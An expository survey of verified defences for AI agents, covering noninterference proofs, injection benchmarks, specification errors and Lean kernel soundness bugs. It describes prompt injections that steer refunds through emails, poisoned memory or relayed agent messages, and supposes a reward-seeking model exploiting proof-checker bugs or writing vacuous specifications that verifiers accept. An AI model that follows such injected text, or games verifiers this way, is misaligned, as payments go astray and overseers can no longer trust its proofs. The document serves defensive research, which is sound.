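Combining the two ideas takes some care. Let μ₀ and μ₁ give the probability of each visible outcome for two sets of inputs that look the same to the observer. Their totals may be below 1, because some runs don't finish. The theorem states that μ₀ and μ₁ are compatible, meaning that some ω exists with

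μ₀ ≤ ω, μ₁ ≤ ω, and a total for ω of at most 1

where ≤ must hold for every outcome. Suppose the shop's assistant chooses between a card refund and store credit, and we compare two emails:

| Outcome | With email 1 | With email 2 | Smallest possible ω |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card refund | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Store credit | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Total | 90% | 90% | 100% |

These are compatible because the 10% of runs that stopped before finishing could account for the whole difference. If email 2 instead led to 40% card refunds and 50% store credit, ω would have to total at least 110%, so the theorem rules this pair out. The theorem also implies that the probabilities must be identical if the program always finishes. Otherwise, the two distributions can differ by at most the average chance of not finishing, which is 10% in the table.

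The proof constructs ω using an altered interpreter, which skips a computation and returns a dummy value as soon as a label shows that the observer may not see it. Because this interpreter never uses the hidden data, it gives the same ω for both inputs. Skipping a computation also removes any chance of getting stuck in it, so every visible outcome is at least as likely as in the real interpreter. This gives μ₀ ≤ ω and μ₁ ≤ ω, as required.

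LLMbda includes a command for endorsing data, which changes only the data's integrity label. A second theorem shows that secrets therefore can't reach public outputs, however freely a program endorses untrusted text. But endorsement does let untrusted text steer actions, so if a program endorses an account number from an email, the programmer has allowed the email to steer the payment.

The interpreter that calls the model is itself the Lean function that the theorems describe, whereas in many verified systems the program that runs differs from the program in the proof. One of its inputs is an oracle, a function that takes the number of the call and the conversation so far and returns a reply. The proofs cover every such function. When the agent runs, the oracle sends a request over the network to a real model. Another theorem shows that running the interpreter with randomly drawn replies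 gives exactly the probabilities in the noninterference theorem. As far as Garby and colleagues know, no earlier program for running an agent was itself the subject of machine-checked security theorems. The network code remains unproved, and their tests simulated the tools inside the language instead of connecting them to a real bank.

### The banking tests

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They had to redesign the usual retry loop because an error message from a real run could taint every later attempt. Their agent first tests its program on an artificial account, where all the data is harmless, and runs it on the real task only once it works. The planning model may include endorsements in the program, but only before it sees any untrusted data.

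The suite has 16 tasks, and each system attempted every task three times. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, the results were:

| System | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| LLMbda agent, labels enforced | 36 of 48 |
| CaMeL without its policies | 32 of 48 |
| CaMeL with its policies | 18 of 48 |

Across three models, attacks on the LLMbda agent also succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. Both successes involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The task required the plan to endorse the file, so the labels could not stop the attack. Without permission to endorse, the agent blocked this attack but also failed some legitimate tasks.

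I don't think the table shows that LLMbda's labels have no effect on performance. With only 16 tasks, the margin of error on the agent's 75% is about 19 percentage points. The agent also enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, which may explain much of its lead. On another model, MiMo-v2.5, it completed 31 runs with endorsement and 26 without, compared with 18 for CaMeL with policies, so endorsement explains only 5 of the 13 extra runs.

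The attack results are even weaker evidence about the labels. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needs an action that the plan would never contain, so planning before reading the email is enough to defeat it. Even with CaMeL's policies switched off, attacks succeeded in only 5 of 622 completed runs. The theorem is much stronger evidence for LLMbda than this benchmark, because the benchmark contains few attacks that labels are needed to stop.

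### Confirming what an assistant remembers

Many assistants save notes for later sessions. A thief might claim in an email that a customer has a new account, and the assistant might save this claim and send a refund to that account a month later, when nobody is looking at the email any more.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks where each note came from. A quarantined model searches the untrusted notes. The model that acts receives only an opaque reference to what the search finds, and can't read the text until someone confirms it. The confirmation screen shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction.

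Jiang and colleagues prove two properties, and Lean has checked the proofs for the single-user part of the system. Action integrity means that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user confirmed for that tool. Reasoning integrity is a form of noninterference. For two runs r₁ and r₂ with the same typed inputs and the same random choices,

shown(r₁) = shown(r₂) ⇒ actions(r₁) = actions(r₂)

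where "shown" includes everything on the confirmation screens and every decision made there. The untrusted notes can differ in any way at all, but if the user sees and decides the same things, the agent does the same things. Untrusted memory can therefore affect the agent only through a screen that somebody could have checked.

The confirmation covers an exact value for one tool, but not the rest of the call or when the call happens. If the clerk confirms an account for one customer's refund, the assistant may later use the same account for another refund without asking again. The shop would need an extra rule that ties each account to its customer.

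Dongol analyses a related mistake, in which a person approves the use of a tool instead of a particular call. If an assistant's owner approves a reply but the approval covers whatever message is sent next, an injected message can go out first and use up the approval. Approving the exact text prevents this, although an attacker who can measure the timing of messages might still learn whether a secret equals the approved text.

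The theorems reduce the problem to one confirmation decision, and the verifier that makes it can still be wrong. In Jiang and colleagues' tests with memory that was already poisoned, no attack succeeded when a language model was the verifier. But even a gate that accepted everything let through only 0% to 10% of attacks, depending on the model, so the tests were a weak check on the verifiers. The tests also didn't include attacks tuned to fool a particular verifier.

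### A proved boundary and a measured defence

*Composable Trust for Language Models* separates the properties it can prove from those it can only measure. It ranks four sources of text: the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and the web. Ordinary code selects the operation from the highest-ranked source and permits an outside action only if the inputs that control it rank high enough. Because the model's text is never one of those inputs, the proof that untrusted text cannot steer an action does not need to assume that the model behaves the same way in two runs.

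Because the number of ranks is finite, a program could check the rules by going through 8,729 configurations of inputs. It found no violation. A short mathematical argument extends the result to longer chains of inputs. In the shop's case, such a system could take the account number only from the clerk's instruction, whatever the email contained.

The email could still affect the wording of an answer. To limit this, the system has the model rewrite lower-ranked text as plain factual statements, then marks each passage with its rank. When this was done with one mid-sized open model, the share of injections that failed to change the answer rose from 27% to 94%, while the share of ordinary tasks done well fell from 77% to 73%. When another model designed attacks specifically against this defence, the defence still resisted 87% of them, although with only 30 scenarios the true figure could plausibly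 be anywhere from 70% to 95%. In one failure, the system wrote a haiku instead of summarising the relationship between two characters.

No attack in these tests authorised an action, as the proof requires. The proof doesn't guarantee the 94% and 87% figures, which a new model or a cleverer attacker could change. It also doesn't cover harm that text can do without any action.

### What labels cost in useful work

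Once an agent reads something labeled secret or untrusted, its output carries the same label, and so does the output of any agent that reads it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks, without using language models, to find out how far better design can contain this spread. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

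Direct links between agents helped most, because a message that passes through an intermediary taints the intermediary too. When 4 out of 20 calls were sensitive, sending everything through a central coordinator made the share of affected calls about 5 percentage points higher than in the best possible layout. Giving all the sensitive tools to the same few agents also helped, as did adding agents, though the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. The shop could have one agent read emails and another handle stock, so that an email doesn't taint the stock orders.

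Even the best layout left many calls with a sensitive label, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to remove labels. Their measure overstates the practical loss, since a policy may allow many calls that carry a label. But the losses in real tests are also large. CaMeL fell from 32 to 18 successful banking runs. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, an agent system built on Haskell's type checker, which completed 15 of 21 workplace chat tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on.

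Existing benchmarks may also understate how much useful work these defences prevent. Wang and colleagues found that most benchmark tasks are fully specified by the user's request, which favours systems that ignore what the agent reads along the way. They also tested eight defences on tasks where the agent must read something to know what to do next, and none combined strong protection, useful work and speed. Jiang and colleagues cite a result from AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing tasks, in which CaMeL completed none of the tasks.

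### Several agents

A guarantee for each agent doesn't cover a group of them. Suppose the shop has one agent that reads emails, another that issues refunds, and a coordinator that passes work between them, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinator treats a summary of an email as untrusted, but then includes it in its message to the refund agent. The refund agent treats the whole message as a trusted instruction from its user, so the summary is no longer marked as untrusted.

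In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), an injection made the last of three CaMeL agents send private data to an outsider. The agents ran without data policies, so the experiment tested only whether untrusted text could change an agent's plan. The paper's remedy sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, with the labels attached. On the paper's benchmark, attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time with this remedy, 0.2% with separately protected agents and 12.9% with no protection. The remedy also reduced the number of completed tasks, though less for the strongest models.

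The small drop from 0.2% to 0.0% doesn't show that protecting each agent separately is good enough. Not all of the benchmark's attacks were designed to cross from one agent to another, and an attacker who knows about that weakness can target it.

### Tests with fixed attacks

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, criticise the field for testing CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems mostly on attacks written before those defences existed. Earlier defences, which tried to recognise malicious text or train models to ignore it, also looked strong in such tests. When other researchers designed attacks specifically for twelve of these earlier defences, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

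A noninterference theorem covers every text an attacker could write, so an attacker can't make a proved theorem false by adapting to the defence. Attackers can still exploit whatever the theorem leaves out, such as a field missing from the policy, a person who confirms the wrong account, or a second agent that drops the labels. Tests with adaptive attackers are useful for finding these gaps.

Narisetty and colleagues ran such a test on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. Progent has no theorem of this kind, and a language model may write its rules. In three runs on AgentDojo with one small open model, Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. The second attack was probably weak, since an attacker who knows the defence should do at least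 as well as one who doesn't. It used a single handwritten template. Nobody has yet tested Progent in this setting against the stronger automated attacks that broke the earlier defences.

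## When the specification is wrong

Suppose a customer covers $20 of an $80 order with a free promotional voucher and pays the other $60 by card. The shop's records list the order as paid in full, so paid(o) is 80. The customer returns everything, the model proposes an $80 refund, and the gate permits it because 0 + 80 = 80. The customer gains $20 in cash from a free voucher. The proof of the refund limit is still correct, but the shop meant to refund no more money than the customer had paid, and paid(o) includes vouchers.

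Shashank distinguishes conformance, which is agreement between a system and its formal specification, from fidelity, which is agreement between the specification and what people meant by it. The refund software conforms to its specification, but the refund limit doesn't match what people meant.

A machine can settle conformance because the software and the formula are both formal objects. A proof shows that every run obeys the rule, a counterexample shows a run that breaks it, and a program can check either one. Fidelity depends on whether a formula matches an intention, and no program can take an intention as input. Writing the intention down in logic would produce another specification, which would raise the same question. A person can, however, refute fidelity by finding one concrete case, such as the voucher, where the specification gives the wrong result. Correct results can't prove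 fidelity, however many there are, because the next case may go wrong.

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right. A program asked to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it might drop both 2s and return 1, 3, 4. Each result satisfies a different precise specification, and only the user knows which result they wanted.

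### How a true proof can mislead

Software can detect some errors in a specification without any information about what its writers intended. Shashank lists eight situations in which a proof gives false assurance, and several could easily arise in the shop.

A rule in the specification may never apply. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for any refund above $500. The specification's author writes the threshold as 50,000, meaning cents, but the gate counts in dollars. No order costs more than $10,000, so no permitted refund can reach the threshold. The verifier then proves that every refund above the threshold has a manager's approval, even if the gate never requires one. Logicians call such a rule vacuously true. To detect it, the verifier can search for a run in which the rule applies. If it proves that no such run exists, the rule is vacuously true.

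A specification's assumptions may exclude the cases that matter. If it assumes that the model never proposes a refund larger than the amount left on an order, the refund limit can still be proved after a programmer deletes the gate's comparison. A model made a similar mistake when Shashank had it formalise the requirements for a hardware queue, which holds data on its way between two circuits. It took an instruction in the documentation, that the sending circuit must not add data while the queue is full, and turned it into an assumption. Two of its rules were vacuous, and every rule it wrote was weaker than the corresponding rule from another model.

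Requirements can contradict each other. For example, one rule might require the shop to refund returned items in full, and another might require it to keep a $5 handling fee on every return. A programmer can write software that provably follows either rule, but not both. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because no run of the software satisfies them all, and the verifier can then prove any rule, even one that the software breaks.

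Finally, a rule may be so weak that it still holds after the software is broken. For example, if we delete the line of the gate that adds each refund to the recorded total, the invariant refunded(o) ≤ paid(o) always holds because the total stays at zero. But the gate will now pay out $80 on an $80 order every time the model requests it. Programmers call this kind of deliberate damage a mutation. If the proof still succeeds after the damage, the specification has missed something. The other invariant in the refund proof, refunded(o) = sent(o), fails on the damaged gate at the first payment.

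None of these checks catches the voucher problem, where the refund limit compares refunds with the wrong number. The limit applies to every order and doesn't contradict the shop's other rules, and the two invariants together detect the missing line.

### The checkout conflict

Contradictions in ordinary requirements can be hard to see. Shashank asked three Claude models to write a checkout function from a prompt with seven rules. One rule made shipping free for orders of $50 or more, and another required that adding items to the cart never lower the amount charged.

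Below $50, shipping costs $4.99. A $49.99 cart therefore costs $54.98, while a $50.00 cart costs $50.00. One more cent of goods lowers the charge by $4.98, so no program can follow both rules. The models resolved the conflict in different ways:

| Model | What its code does | Rule it breaks | Own tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 5.5 | Charges $4.98 for shipping on a $50.00 cart | Free shipping from $50 | 134 |
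| Sonnet 5.5 | Lets the charge fall from $54.98 to $50.00 | Adding items never lowers the charge | 196 |
| Opus 5.5 | Charges only 2 cents for shipping on a $49.98 cart | The shipping price below $50 | 745 |

Each model wrote tests that matched its own choice. All three mentioned the conflict in their replies, but a developer who looked only at the test results would not have known about it.

FCP, Shashank's verification tool, found the conflict in 17 to 65 seconds, before any code existed. It takes the numbers in the rules, tries neighbouring values such as $49.99 and $50.00, and uses a solver to check whether any pair of charges would satisfy every rule. A more general search, based on when each rule applies, reported the rules as consistent because it never tried a value at the threshold.

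FCP then raised three questions for the person who wrote the prompt: which rule takes priority at $50, whether the $50 refers to the price before or after discounts, and how the program should round half a cent. If that person gives free shipping priority, Sonnet's code meets all the remaining requirements, and the other two programs need changes.

### When a model checks its own work

The checkout was one of ten programming tasks in Shashank's study, each with a planted conflict. The same three models wrote programs and tests for every task. Every program passed its own tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have approved all 33 violations of the requirements. Comparing the programs would rarely have revealed a problem, because in the other nine tasks all three models resolved the conflict the same way, and in eight of those their programs behaved identically on every input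 tried.

The 33 out of 33 result shows that tests can't reveal a conflict that their author has already settled in the code. It is little evidence of how well the models program, since nobody can write code that follows contradictory rules.

The hardware study better measures how often a formal check misleads. It used correct versions of four circuit designs, 28 versions with one deliberate defect each, and versions that a model wrote. Two copies of Claude Sonnet each translated every design's requirements into formal rules, without seeing the circuits or each other's work. All 98 translations were well-formed, but only 44 matched the intended meaning, which Shashank had recorded in a reference version. In 56 of the 244 cases where a design violated a requirement (23%), the verifier still proved the model's version of that requirement.

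Shashank also inserted 161 errors into the reference rules to find out which mistakes are the most dangerous. Of these, 71 would have allowed a faulty design to be certified, and all but three of those were of three kinds: a conclusion replaced by "true", a trigger with the wrong reset condition, and an assumption that the trigger never occurs. None of the 15 time limits that were off by one cycle would have allowed this, so a rule that checks almost nothing is more dangerous than one that is slightly wrong.

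The two models' translations disagreed 45 times, and at least one was wrong each time. This is expected, because two different rules can't both match a single intended meaning, so the result mainly confirms that the comparison raised no false alarms. The agreements are more informative. Nine were right and two were wrong. Both errors concerned a circuit that gives several users access to a shared resource in turn, where both models translated an ambiguous sentence too literally.

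FCP accepted none of the 244 violations, but it also sent many correct results to a person for review. The table shows how this depends on the standard for accepting a requirement without review:

| Standard for acceptance | Accepted on correct designs | Wrongly accepted on faulty designs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The verifier proves one model's rule | 92 of 104 | 56 of 244 |
| The verifier proves both models' rules | 77 of 104 | 10 of 244 |
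| The rules are also equivalent wherever the other requirements hold, and the verifier proves those too | 31 of 104 | 0 of 244 |
| The rules are equivalent in every situation | 7 of 104 | 0 of 244 |

Eliminating false assurance left people to examine at least 73 of the 104 results on correct designs. The improvement from 7 to 31 came entirely from one of the four designs, so it may not carry over to other designs.

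In the programming tasks, FCP wrongly certified three violations, all on a gift card. The rules added a $5 bonus to any load of $100 or more, capped the balance at $500, and required the program to reject "a load that would take it over" the cap. A literal reading allows a load of $495.01 on an empty card, even though the bonus then raises the balance to $500.01. Both translating models and all three programming models counted the bonus towards the cap and rejected the load. Many shops might prefer this reading, but the prompt's author should have been able to choose. FCP also proved the models' code correct under this reading for call sequences of every length, which strengthened the evidence that the code conforms to the specification but not that the specification is faithful to the prompt.

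### How models specified PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney faced the same problem in their containment proof for the agent framework PocketFlow, because language models wrote the specification. A model that can see the code may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. For example, if the shop's gate didn't count earlier refunds, such a specification might require only that each new refund be no larger than the payment, and the faulty gate would pass.

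Moon and Varshney therefore use an information barrier. The step that writes the safety property receives a description of the interface and a template, but not the code. Let R stand for the interface description and the template, θ for the model's weights, P for the resulting property and I for the implementation. The barrier ensures that

MI(P; I | R, θ) = 0

where MI, or mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Once R and θ are known, the property reveals nothing more about the code. The formula doesn't exclude what the model already knew, however. PocketFlow is public, so information about its code may be in θ from training.

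A later step sees the code and builds the rest of the specification and the proof, but can't weaken the property. The result then has to pass three gates before the final verification:

- Resolution: Dafny must be able to parse and type-check the files within 30 seconds.
- Vacuity: The pipeline strips the invariant down to a basic check that the state is well-formed, and empties the proofs. Verification must now fail. If it succeeds, the specification demands too little.
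- Discrimination: A model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file, and verification must fail again.

Moon and Varshney tested the barrier by running the process with and without it on two agents. For the agent that reads files, the template fitted well and the barrier made little difference. Without the barrier, the specification picked up a few details from the code but still imposed real requirements.

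For the agent that retrieves documents, the template had no field for the agent's actions. With the barrier in place, the model used an existing field as a stand-in. Without the barrier, the model could see that the field didn't match the code, and left it empty. The safety rule covered every entry in that field, so with no entries it was vacuously true, and the specification passed all three gates. In the shop, this would be like proving that every refund in a log is within the limit when the software never writes to the log.

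The gates missed the problem because they work by damaging the proof's invariant and checking that the damaged versions fail. Those versions did fail, because the invariant still contained other requirements, but nothing tested whether each safety rule had anything to apply to. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every safety rule has at least one entry to cover in some reachable state. Their four runs show that a specification can pass all three gates and leave an agent's actions unchecked, but not how often models leave a field empty like this.

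### Errors in human specifications

People also write faulty specifications, even for small programs. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 short programming exercises, each with an English description and a human-written Lean specification. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 write their own specifications from the descriptions, then try to prove them equivalent to the official ones. An agent that decided a proof was impossible had to explain why.

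This process found errors in 80 of the 161 official specifications, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. In another 13 exercises, the official specification was sound but the English description allowed other valid readings. One faulty specification, for an encryption exercise, required the program to decrypt. Another required the smallest prime number in a list instead of the largest. A program that always answers "YES" would have satisfied a third specification.

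In 48 of the 80, the specification expressed an idea incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Suppose the shop wants a rule that if an order exists, its refunds stay within the limit. Writing "the order exists and its refunds stay within the limit" makes the rule false for every order number that doesn't exist, so no software can satisfy it. Missing brackets caused 12 more errors.

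A specification that is too strict usually blocks the proof, so somebody notices the error, but one that is too weak still allows a proof. Claude proved programs correct for 34 of the 81 exercises with a faulty specification or a faulty helper function. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 where the error had weakened the specification, but on only 21 of the other 64.

The benchmark's test for equivalence had a similar weakness. It treated two specifications P and Q as equivalent if, for every program f,

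(∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

where x ranges over all inputs. If no program can satisfy P on every input, and none can satisfy Q, both sides are always false and the statement is true. P and Q may require entirely different things. Claude proved two equivalences of this empty kind.

Probably fewer than half of the specifications in serious use are wrong. CLEVER came with complete correctness proofs for only four exercises, so hardly anyone had tried to prove a program against most of its specifications. But the exercises are much simpler than most software people want to verify.

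### Letting the model write the specification

AI agents found these errors, so people may want them to write the specifications as well. Over several attempts, Claude wrote specifications that the audit counted as valid for 159 of the 161 exercises, although this count relies mostly on the agents' own judgement. Kleppmann expects that as proving becomes automatic, the main challenge will be defining the specification correctly, which gives people a strong reason to automate that step too.

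But a guarantee depends on the model if the model chooses what to guarantee. The refund proof shows that G(run(o₁, o₂, …)) holds for every possible sequence of outputs, where G is a rule chosen by the shop. If the untrusted model chooses G instead, it could return any formula, including "true", which every program satisfies. The proof would then succeed but establish nothing about the program. The guarantee is useful only if the model chose a good rule, and the proof can't ensure that it did.

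A model can choose a bad specification without being malicious. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java methods that a verifier had accepted, nearly all of them written by language models. Of these, 22.7% placed no condition on the method's result. In 5.6%, the submitted code differed from the original program, usually because the model had rewritten the method. Only 35.6% both allowed most correct results and ruled out most wrong ones. Most of the models were old by late 2026, so current ones may do better.

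One of the methods swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone. The verifier accepted the model's specification, which required only that a lowercase letter produce some capital letter. A method that turned every lowercase letter into "A" would have passed. The specification also assumed that the input was never a character such as "+", which the real method handles correctly.

A model can still draft a specification if somebody reads it closely, as volunteers did with the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Close reading is practical for the shop's refund limit, which is one line long, but it gets harder as the rules multiply. Even one line can mislead a reader who doesn't know what "paid" includes, as in the voucher example.

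### Second readings, mutations and questions

One way to catch such errors is to have several models formalise the same text and compare the results. This works only if the models work separately. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026), one model wrote formal conditions for joining a clinical trial, such as a minimum age, and another wrote a program to check the same conditions. Dafny then checked the program against the formal conditions. When both models received the same list of conditions, already extracted from the text, the check succeeded at once for 50 of 52 documents, because the shared list left almost no room for their outputs to differ.

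When each model read the original text, the two agreed on only 59.3% of documents, even with the same model in both roles. Agreement fell to 15.4% for documents with eight or more conditions. A newer pair of models agreed on 34.4%. Agreement was low partly because Maji prompted one model to read literally and the other to infer the intended meaning. There was also no reference version, so the newer models may have read the documents better than the older ones despite disagreeing more. In one case of apparent agreement, the program called the other model's formula instead of working out any conditions itself.

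Separate readings don't help when the models share a misreading, as they did with the gift card. Shashank's remedy is to have an extra model adopt whichever interpretation of an ambiguous phrase the others rejected. Any requirement that depends on the choice then goes to the author. This removed all three false certificates, but it also held back 12 of 87 correct ones. A looser rule held back only three. Shashank designed both rules after seeing the failure and hasn't yet tested the looser one on new tasks. The remedy also works only if somebody marks the phrase as ambiguous.

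Mutation tests can reveal rules that are too weak. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) inserts faults into a circuit and checks whether the model's rules catch them. Any faults they miss go back to the model, which strengthens the rules. The better sets of rules eventually caught 90% to 100% of valid faults. Misu and colleagues change a method's results instead of its code, and score the rules about inputs and results separately, so the feedback shows which rule to fix and whether to make it stronger or weaker. With this feedback, all three coding agents they tried wrote good specifications for more tasks.

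Such tests can find mistakes that experts miss. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated test showed that a program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list. However, mutation tests need an example of correct behaviour, usually the existing program. If the program and the specification share a misreading, the tests count it as correct. In the shop example, every mutation of the gate could fail verification even though the original gate still let customers exchange vouchers for cash.

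The shop's owner can explain what the shop meant without reading any logic, by answering a question like "A customer paid $60 by card and $20 with a free voucher, and returns everything. Should they get $80 in cash?" Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that asks about concrete examples like this when possible versions of a program give different results. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%, though the tasks were small. The owner's answer stays useful after the code changes, and the shop could apply it to any later gate or model.

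People have to be willing to answer the questions. The hardware study left people with between 8 and 27 decisions for each set of rules, and an automated review of the gift card produced 24 questions. For short requests, formal tools may not find more problems than a model told to ask questions. Shashank tried FCP on short programming problems that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. FCP produced a question backed by a solver's result for 34 of the 53 rewritten problems it could review. The same model without tools, told to ask before writing code, produced questions about 56 of 60. However, most of FCP's questions have the advantage of including a concrete example.

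Both approaches depend on some reader noticing an ambiguity. If every model translates "paid" as the total in the shop's records, the formal rules they write will match, and nobody will ask the owner about vouchers.

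## What the guarantee still trusts

Suppose the shop's owner answers the voucher question, and a programmer changes paid(o) so that it counts only the customer's own money. The refund limit now matches what the shop means, but the guarantee is still conditional. In full, it has the form

(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) ⇒ no order receives more in refunds than the customer paid

where each A is an assumption about a part of the system that the proof takes as given. These parts make up the trusted base:

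| Layer | What must be right | A possible failure in the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | The rule matches what people want | Vouchers count as money |
| Records and initial labels | The gate's data is true and has the right origin | An account number from an email carries a trusted label |
| Parser | The gate and the payment service read the same action | One reads $30 and the other $300 |
| Gate | The running code behaves like the version in the proof | Two copies run at once |
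| Proof checker | It accepts no false proof | Nobody notices that the gate lacks its comparison |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code prescribes | A huge amount turns into a negative number |
| Runtime | The supporting code manages memory correctly | Customer text overwrites a recorded total |
| Operating system | Other programs can't reach the gate's memory or keys | Another program reads the key to the payment service |
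| Hardware | Memory keeps its contents | One flipped bit turns a recorded $80 into $16 |

Two parsers can read the same well-formed record differently. If a refund record contains the amount twice, first as 30 and then as 300, some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. If the gate checks 30 and then forwards the original text, the payment service may pay 300. The shop can prevent this by having the gate write a new message from the values it checked.

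Moon and Varshney give a similar list for PocketFlow and add the relations that connect their abstract model to the concrete one. They name three sources of failure in a deployed system: a refinement proof that fails, an outside effect that bypasses the modelled events, and a policy that omits something people wanted. The last two can go unnoticed. Dafny reports a failed proof, but it is also part of their trusted base, and a bug could make it accept a faulty gate without warning.

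### Where CompCert's bugs were

Past bugs in CompCert, the verified C compiler, show which layers tend to fail. Monniaux and Boulmé examined its trusted base and the bugs fixed over the years. None of the bugs were in the proved parts. Two were in the rules that turn C text into the form the proof starts from, and a few were in the formal descriptions of processors. Most were in the last step, where unproved code expands the compiler's instructions and prints them as text for the assembler.

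A version of CompCert for one processor family printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result. The proof covered only the compiler's internal form of the instruction, which was correct. Few programs use this instruction, so the bug went unnoticed until developers compiled randomly generated programs. Another bug, in the code for copying blocks of memory, produced wrong programs on four kinds of processor without an error message.

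A false assumption can also be harmless until somebody relies on it. Several of CompCert's processor descriptions omitted registers that certain instructions overwrite. The compiler happened not to keep anything important in those registers, so its output was still correct. But a programmer could have added an optimisation that used those registers, proved it correct and shipped a compiler that produced wrong code.

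Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs caused by CompCert's use of axioms to call unproved code, or by the tool that translates Coq programs into OCaml. They note that academic researchers focus heavily on these parts, while the printing code lacked systematic tests. This suggests the shop should test the code that sends a payment as carefully as the comparison in the gate, because a programmer who swaps two fields in the payment message can cause a wrong payment even when the gate decides correctly.

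### Two bugs outside the proofs of lean-zip

A newer project followed the same pattern. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original for any input smaller than a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), from the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that evidence of the proofs wouldn't make Claude stop searching early, then told it to look for vulnerabilities.

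In about 19 hours, Claude ran the library on more than 105 million generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads ZIP file headers, for which nobody had proved any theorems. A 156-byte file with a header that listed its contents as several exabytes could crash the program, which would try to reserve that much memory. The other was in the Lean runtime, where a size calculation could overflow, so the program reserved too little memory and could write past the end of it. This bug was in every version of Lean up to then, and it affected even programs whose proofs were correct.

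The round-trip theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker would send a specially made file. A user who knows only that lean-zip is "verified" could easily assume the theorem covers such files too.

### The Lean kernel bugs of 2026

A bug in a proof checker can be worse because it can make a false theorem look proved. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq. They still think it very unlikely that such a bug has affected CompCert. Somebody would have to trigger it by accident, in code that looks innocent to reviewers, and the resulting error would have to be rare enough to escape testing.

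That argument assumes that the author of the proof isn't looking for a bug, but a model that earns a reward for each accepted proof might be. Lean is especially exposed because it lets a proof's author run programs while it builds the proof. Mathematicians use these metaprograms to search for proof steps, but they run in the same process as the kernel, so a hostile one can interfere with it.

In *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, posted in January, Hanson (2026) gave a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed two checking tools. In the discussion, Henrik Böving, who works on a stricter tool called Comparator, explained that everyday Lean assumes a well-meaning user so that it can be fast. Proofs from a possibly hostile author need a separate check. Comparator, which exports the finished proof as plain data and checks that data, rejected Hanson's example. But Comparator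 must also trust other components. Lean's *Comparator* lists a Lean installation, a sandbox and an exporter among them, with the independent kernel nanoda as an option.

On July 22, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a bug that let a hostile metaprogram make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). The bug did not affect Comparator, and hostile metaprograms already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted.

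Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof contained no "sorry" and passed the kernel. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a kernel bug, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. According to the notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), the bug could be exploited even through Comparator.

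The false disproof had also passed nanoda. In slides from June, Lean (2026) had argued that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone, but here both kernels accepted the disproof. Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains why in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026). The official kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, so a proof could put anything there. nanoda did check that part, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug that let through one kind of bad expression. The disproof put that kind of expression in the part the official kernel didn't check.

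Using both kernels still made the attack harder, because it needed two bugs instead of one, and the current version of nanoda rejected the proof. But an attacker doesn't submit random proofs, and needs only one that exploits a bug in each kernel. The benefit is therefore smaller than multiplying error rates suggests. That calculation would let through only one faulty proof in a million if each kernel wrongly accepted one in a thousand. It also assumes that the kernels' errors are independent, which they may not be. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied the design of that part.

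Version 4.33.0 followed on August 10 with fixes for three more soundness bugs (Lean, 2026). One affected Comparator, but only for users who hadn't also turned on an external checker such as nanoda. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) points out that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

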